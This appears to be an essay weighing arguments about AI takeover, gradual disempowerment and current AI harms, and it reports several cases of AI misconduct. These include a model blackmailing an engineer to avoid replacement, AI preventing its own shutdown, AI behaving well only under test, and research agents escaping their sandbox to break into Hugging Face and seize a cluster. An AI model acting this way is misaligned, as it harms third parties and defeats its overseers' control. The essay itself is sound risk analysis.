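Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of reaching one of the two plateaus still needs to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would otherwise work to get the risk down to 5%.

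The method makes optimists explain what they are relying on. But the percentages in the table are illustrations, and giving each story a 50% chance may reflect ignorance more than evidence. Listing more survival stories would lower the result, just as adding premises lowers Carlsmith's. The stories could also fail from a common cause, because the competition that prevents a ban could make companies rush their work on alignment and oversight. The figures cover thousands of years, so they can't be compared directly with an estimate for 2070.

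The case against oversight relies heavily on that long period, because even a tiny steady risk eventually adds up. But if the risk started at 1% a year and then fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed 10%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities will keep creating dangerous periods before safety methods catch up. They may be right, but that is a prediction about future engineering, which nobody can deduce from the length of time involved.

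They also argue that an AI accident might persuade governments to ban AI, just as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped to end the use of airships. A safety measure that prevented a moderate accident might therefore remove the warning that would have prevented a worse one. In a published reply, Vredenburgh objects that an official who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a mere means. Waiting for an unplanned accident isn't a good strategy either, because the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without killing everyone.

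### Would a superintelligence want that much power?

Even if power is useful for most goals, an AI wouldn't necessarily seize it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some things, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and the usual arguments for instrumental convergence establish little more than the first.

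Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but be unwilling to ruin humanity to get it.

Thorstad accepts that AI will probably be misaligned to some degree, but some misalignment is harmless. Nobody would need to fear a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. In one failure, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad argues that such mistakes are typical of very simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone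 tumours so it could test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model already well behind the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is a serious objection, but a model's answer is better evidence of what it understands than of what it would do with real power. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank also depends on other values that matter enough to him, and whether an AI would have such values is the point in dispute. Developers will also build a great many systems, and a single sufficiently powerful one of this kind might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

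Still, under this reply only some systems would go that far. People therefore need to know how many, and they can't work that out from instrumental convergence.

Researchers led by Alexander Turner tried to answer this mathematically in 2021. In a simplified case, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a world with nine other states and settle in whichever it likes best. If each of the ten states is equally likely to carry the highest reward, shutting down is the best choice only one time in ten. Their theorems show more generally that, for most possible sets of rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

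Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, then by the same reasoning the best state is there about 92% of the time. If most agents really would go to Dreamland, people have an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

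Thorstad adds that training does not pick goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but those four acts were not equally likely. He is right about this. The theorems show what would happen if rewards were shuffled arbitrarily, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why real training would produce dangerous goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares try to do.

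### Do machines need a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that competed with each other. Machines have no such history, so they would not want to take over unless someone gave them that desire. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He also thought it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what people asked it to do.

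These arguments work well against films in which robots hate their makers, but they are weaker against instrumental convergence, which does not depend on hatred, pride or fear. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even fetching coffee gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In his other point, Pinker confuses understanding a request with caring about it. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, for example, but still use contraception.

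LeCun's more practical reply to Russell was that competent designers would make sure they could add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen. Engineers make most technology safe this way, and it would probably work for an AI system that accepted corrections. It might fail if the system could hide the fault or prevent the correction, so the disagreement is about whether developers will find such faults before AI can do either.

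### Could AI remain a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that humanity will suddenly face a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Power depends on access to money, machines and institutions, and people can decide how much of that access to give AI.

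They also think the usual disaster stories leave out ordinary caution. Before an AI could run a power grid or an army, it would have to work well in less important jobs, where its faults would show. Making sure it has good goals is only one form of protection. Organisations can also restrict its permissions, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and keep other systems working if it fails, as they already do with unreliable software and dishonest employees.

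Hospitals and power companies usually do behave this way, but AI companies are less cautious, and a superintelligence would probably appear first at one of them. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so it could gain influence over the development of its successors long before the rest of the economy had adopted it. A deceptive system might also do well in minor jobs in order to get better ones. Restricted permissions don't protect against an AI that can break into systems nobody meant it to use, which some misaligned agents have already tried to do.

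Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are worth having whoever is right about superintelligence, since a system with limited access would have to get past more obstacles to cause harm. But companies might remove those limits to compete, so the use of such safeguards in other industries doesn't show that AI companies will keep them.

### Killing everyone is harder than taking control

Even a hostile superintelligence would have trouble killing every human being. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he led on this question at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. They examined only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

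They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. If an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

A pandemic was a more plausible route to extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of germs that would kill nearly everyone infected, but an AI would still have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

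Humanity could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The world produces a greater weight of plastic each year, but an AI would have to get the gases made without anyone stopping it.

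Vermeer's team found that to succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. They thought it plausible that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. Their hypothesis therefore did not hold, although they showed that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause.

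People who expect extinction can reply that a superintelligence might find a method that three researchers didn't think of. That possibility is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that such a method exists. They can also question the first of the four requirements. An AI that had already taken control might kill people as a side effect, for example by covering farmland with factories and solar panels. Carlsmith includes this kind of indifference to people's food, water and climate among the ways AI could cause mass destruction.

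The last requirement affects the likely order of events. AI runs on electricity and computer chips, and people still operate the power stations and chip factories. Until robots can do that work, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, so a system that understood its situation would keep people alive. It might take control much earlier, through hacking, bribery or threats, or by making itself too useful to switch off. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against sudden extinction in the near future, but they provide almost no evidence about loss of control.

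The arguments about goals also support loss of control better than they support extinction. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to stop people from interfering, and taking away their power would be enough for that. It would need a further reason to kill everyone, such as competition for land and energy or a fear that people will fight back. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might leave them alive, since it could probably spare a small part of the Earth. Cappelen and colleagues imagine people flourishing within limits in a kind of wildlife refuge.

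Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if people lose their autonomy and can no longer make meaningful choices. But if AI ran the government and left people largely free in their private lives, they would say that humanity had survived. Carlsmith would very probably call the same world an existential catastrophe if the loss of power was permanent and people had not chosen it. He thinks it may eventually be right to share power with AI, but he wants people to decide that deliberately, knowing what they are giving up.

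## Could AI bring civilisation down without a singularity?

Several researchers describe ways AI could bring civilisation down without an intelligence explosion. In some, AI much like today's makes wars, pandemics or failures of basic services more likely or harder to handle. In others, AI gradually becomes good enough to replace people in almost all work, and people lose their influence along with their jobs. It is fairly easy to show how such harms could be serious, but much harder to show that they would be permanent.

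### Sudden blows and slow erosion

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that society could survive one at a time but that together weaken its ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

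Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

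Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because disinformation has left people divided and distrustful. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

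In this scenario, harms that people usually study separately could make each other worse. A country can cope with either a long blackout or a lot of distrust in its government, but it is much harder to cope with both at once.

However, this is a thought experiment without probabilities, and its last step has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why survivors couldn't rebuild, and the world recovered from Covid-19. Without such an explanation, her scenario describes a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

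### Making other disasters more likely

AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe several ways existing kinds of AI could worsen older dangers.

One pathway leads to nuclear war. Governments come to believe that the leader in AI will dominate the world, so they race to develop it and treat each other's progress as a threat. AI also helps them hack each other's systems and steal secrets. As tension grows, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. A large nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, ruin harvests and cause a worldwide famine.

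AI could also make a pandemic worse. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so their algorithms favour posts that hold people's attention, including posts that make them angry. False claims spread, and people lose trust in the authorities. When a deadly virus appears, fewer people accept quarantines, masks or vaccines, and more of them die. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the vaccine conspiracy theories that spread during Covid-19.

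Each step is plausible, but a pathway can greatly raise the risk of mass death while adding little existential risk. Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry over AI raised the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and that one such war in twenty would end civilisation for good. AI would then add five percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe, but only a quarter of a point to existential risk. The RAND team concluded that some people would probably survive even if every warhead exploded, which is a reason to keep the estimate of existential risk low, though survival alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

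In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of their pathways, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance affects only one. They tentatively conclude that tension between states deserves more attention. But counting connections ignores their strength, and one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

### A race that ends in war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains in more detail how competition between the United States and China could lead to war. Military automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but a state that was losing ground might be tempted to, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a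 precedent for automating launch decisions.

AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Spy satellites can count missiles but can't show how good a rival's AI is, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain an unbeatable lead might attack first, perhaps by bombing data centres. The most likely flashpoint is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of war.

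Much of this argument concerns AGI or superintelligence, but the danger of a first strike doesn't depend on anyone building either. A government could start a war to prevent an intelligence explosion even if one would never have happened.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence. China doesn't appear to be, at least in public, and the United States has loosened its limits on selling China powerful chips. But a race could still start if each government believes the other is racing.

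### How people could stop mattering

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which humanity loses control without a war or a takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but employers and governments also have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative to get anything done. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear.

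Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that let AI decide. People would stop training for jobs that AI was about to take, which would leave even fewer people able to do them. Companies now have a strong reason to make what ordinary people want, because wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%. That reason would weaken if wages shrank.

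People might still live well on investments or government payments while losing their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to die out. AI that writes, recommends and reads material could keep such ideas alive. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

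States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. The comparison doesn't prove that democracy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

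Fixing one of these systems could also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to go hungry. But people would then rely on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their work or taxes.

None of this requires a sudden jump in ability or misaligned AI, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. But it does require AI that can replace people in almost every role, which is much more than today's systems can do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast based on incentives. The decline they predict had not yet appeared in labour's share of the US economy, which they describe as stable for over a century.

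### Power that nobody can take back

A few people might gain the power that most others lost. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce that need. Kulveit and colleagues think a government with advanced AI might be able to stop protests before they grow.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance makes a lasting, repressive regime more likely. They cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found governments using the technology in every major region of the world, including in advanced democracies. This is good evidence that the tools of repression are spreading, but it doesn't show that regimes with those tools last longer.

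A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it dominated the world or if similar regimes took over everywhere, because otherwise some countries would remain free. A large enough lead in AI might let one regime dominate the world. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay ahead, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could give the same power to a dictator in the United States.

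### Is AI wearing down public judgement?

Kasirzadeh's scenario and the pandemic pathway both assume that AI makes the public worse at judging what is true. Experiments can test part of this assumption by measuring how much AI changes people's opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people in Britain rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Most later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

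| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

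Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, about half of the effect of such conversations remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, told AFP about the experiments.

But people in these experiments had agreed to the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret propaganda in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them chatbots for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

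The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to have political arguments. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world.

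These results weaken the idea that chatbots could radically change a whole population's views without people noticing. They don't rule out smaller effects, and a 1-point shift can decide a close election. The experiment also covered only one policy and one source of information, and people may seek out open conversations about politics with AI as they use it more.

The experiments also measured changes of opinion rather than loss of judgement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes their mind after reading accurate facts may be judging better than before. Neither study tested the greater danger for Kasirzadeh's scenario, which is that people stop believing anything, including true reports, because any recording could be fake.

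### Wouldn't people notice and stop it?

Slow disasters leave time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that amplifies harms but omit feedback that limits them. People organise against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and politics to adopt AI differently, which makes it less likely that people everywhere will lose influence in the same way.

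This is a serious weakness in any account that treats people as spectators. Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process: AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and countries or firms that held back would fall behind. But they don't show that these pressures would always defeat resistance, and governments have restricted profitable technologies before.

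The history of the Luddites also supports the other side. They noticed the harm and fought it, but the machines stayed. Workers later won better pay and the vote partly because factories and armies needed them, and AI might remove that bargaining power. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines violent conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost theirs to it, and thinks that merely expecting a singularity could cause sudden social upheaval.

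A second objection is that calling these outcomes "existential" stretches the word to cover ordinary decline. The objection is fair against any scenario that ends with a poorer, more divided or less democratic world and assumes it will stay that way. Empires have fallen and dictatorships have ended, often within a lifetime. But a slow harm can be existential if it removes the means of recovery.

Decline has usually been reversible because bad systems still needed people. A government that let its population starve eventually lost its workers and soldiers, and often its power as well. If machines grew the food, protected the government and generated the tax revenue, the same government could survive indefinitely, and a general strike would achieve little if people did only 5% of the work.

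Lost skills could make recovery harder still. If nobody had learned to run hospitals or power stations without AI, switching it off might kill more people than leaving it on. Competition could also stop countries from giving up AI, even if they wanted to, because each would fear doing so while its rivals kept it. And if the same system covered the whole world, there would be no outside country to defeat it or show people a better way to live.

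Gradual disempowerment and automated dictatorship therefore have a stronger claim to be existential risks than the blackouts and riots Kasirzadeh describes, which would leave survivors free to rebuild. They are also further from anything that has happened, since people still do most of the world's work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. This could give people a warning while they still have enough influence to act on it.

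## How much harm does AI do now, and what could it do soon?

Gradual disempowerment and automated dictatorship are forecasts, but people already use AI to commit fraud, make fake sexual images and break into computers. AI agents have also attacked real companies without anyone telling them to. Records of these harms are patchy, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

### What incident counts measure

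The AI Incident Database, which Grey and Segerie cite for their figure of over 1,000 incidents, depends heavily on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical review, uses the database to track new incidents and lists 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. AI may have done more harm, but more people were also using it and more journalists were looking for stories about it, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise.

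The database also gives every incident the same weight. A self-driving car that hits one cyclist counts once, and so does an image generator that produces millions of sexual pictures. A hiring program that rejects good applicants isn't counted if no reporter finds out. Incident counts help show what kinds of things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how fast the harm is growing.

### Harms already under way

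The best figure for fraud comes from the FBI, whose Internet Crime Complaint Center received over 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is around 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. The true share could be much higher, because someone who sends money to a cloned voice may never find out that it was fake, and many victims don't report the crime. But criminals would have stolen some of this money without AI. In one large case in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the company's finance chief, were deepfakes. Bengio and colleagues found that such crimes are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

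Sexual deepfakes may affect more people. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit fakes within a year. The estimate comes from surveys, so it includes cases that never reached the police, but it misses children who didn't know about the images or didn't want to mention them. It also leaves out adults and most countries. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million were less serious than the word "deepfake" suggests.

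Discrimination is harder to count because rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed. In a US lawsuit, job applicant Derek Mobley accuses the software company Workday of screening out people who are older, Black or disabled. In May 2025, a judge allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40 also. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. A biased tool used at that scale could affect many people, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were unfair, if any.

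Having a person make the final decision may not do much to correct an AI system's bias. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. When the advice was severely biased in favour of one race, people followed it about 90% of the time. The experiment did not test how biased real hiring tools are.

It is hard to tell whether chatbots caused the deaths linked to them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people. But around one American adult in twenty has serious suicidal thoughts in a given year, so many of these users would have been at risk anyway. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot helped them, made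 things worse or had no effect.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Seven more suits against the company followed in November. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several similar cases, so no court decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths. A count of lawsuits misses deaths that families never connected with a chatbot, and it may include deaths to which a chatbot did not contribute.

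London's Metropolitan Police publish unusually detailed figures on surveillance. In the year to September 2025, they scanned over 3 million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests with its help. They recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The error rate is tiny, but ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely. The more serious worry is that surveillance can frighten people away from a protest even when it works perfectly, and the figures don't measure that effect. Governments that use surveillance for repression also have no reason to publish how well it works.

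The best evidence on lost entry-level work comes from payroll records. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in this way. The economists compared workers within the same firms, so the decline was not just due to some firms doing badly. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and young programmers may have suffered most when that hiring stopped.

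Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the US labour market as a whole that October. Both results can be right, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Bengio and colleagues also describe little effect on total employment but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers.

### Cyberattacks

All these harms are contained, though some are fatal. A large enough cyberattack could do far more damage. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and government-linked groups now use AI in their operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords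 that Claude listed as stolen didn't work.

Warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks became more urgent in 2026. In June, intelligence agencies said in a joint statement that governments and businesses should expect such attacks soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, gave a similar warning in an open letter. They were especially worried about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

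A few days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Under the safety framework OpenAI published in 2025, this meant roughly that the model could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. AI and security companies can profit from frightened customers, so their warnings deserve some suspicion, but OpenAI's warning is more credible because the company was also restricting something it could have sold.

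Even so, killing millions of people with a cyberattack would be difficult. NotPetya, the costliest attack on record, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, but no deaths from it have been confirmed. An attack would have to cut off electricity, water or food over a huge area for weeks, while engineers worked to restore them. AI makes this more plausible because it could help a small group attack many systems at once. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses and fix them first, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will benefit more.

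### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

AI can also find flaws that no single company can fix. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so everyone who relies on the affected methods will eventually have to replace them.

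The two companies did not name the methods or reveal how to exploit the weaknesses. They see no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and depend on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

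US officials had given a more confusing account three days before. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two positions are compatible if no attacker knows about the weaknesses yet. An attacker who finds them later could still read encrypted messages copied years earlier, so secrets that must last for decades may already be at risk.

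Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing which methods they affect. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a briefing from the United States, that the discovery was new and valid. AI has clearly become better at finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude to weaken a proposed digital signature scheme and improve an attack on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but the December discoveries affect cryptography that people rely on.

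Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are probably right if other developers are close behind, and early discovery gives defenders time to switch to replacement methods. But a few companies and governments now know about flaws that everyone else is still exposed to. A hostile group that found the same flaws before the switch was complete might read private communications or impersonate trusted organisations. The damage could be enormous but still reversible, since the replacement methods already exist.

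### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and other organisations gave AI models and expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in Anthropic's testing, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' success rate on a bioweapons planning task by a factor of 2.5. This was just below Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards, which the company applied anyway.

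Carrying out a plan takes practical skill as well. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Some could use AI, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. At that time, AI could answer written questions very well, but this did not make novices competent in the laboratory. The trial is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI has improved a great deal since. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who need less help.

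Safeguards are a second barrier, but they have gaps. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a February 2026 report by Anthropic on tests in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. In some of them, Claude was "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". Such small help is far from causing a pandemic, but the finding matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may be less careful when it does the same work in a different setting.

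Unlike AI-assisted fraud, AI's help with biological weapons has caused little recorded harm, but it could cause much more, because a pathogen can spread without further effort by the attacker. That makes biological weapons the strongest candidate for a global catastrophe from AI within a few years. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to overcome the obstacles that the RAND team identified, such as the difficulty of reaching people who had isolated themselves.

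### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

When AI is used for fraud, hacking or weapons development, a person chooses to do harm, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's systems without being asked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant many of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system, and some reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who handled the next stage did not realise how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the system, which wiped the messages, and then restarted their tests. By 8 July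 the agents had a new message board.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material to a public page. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

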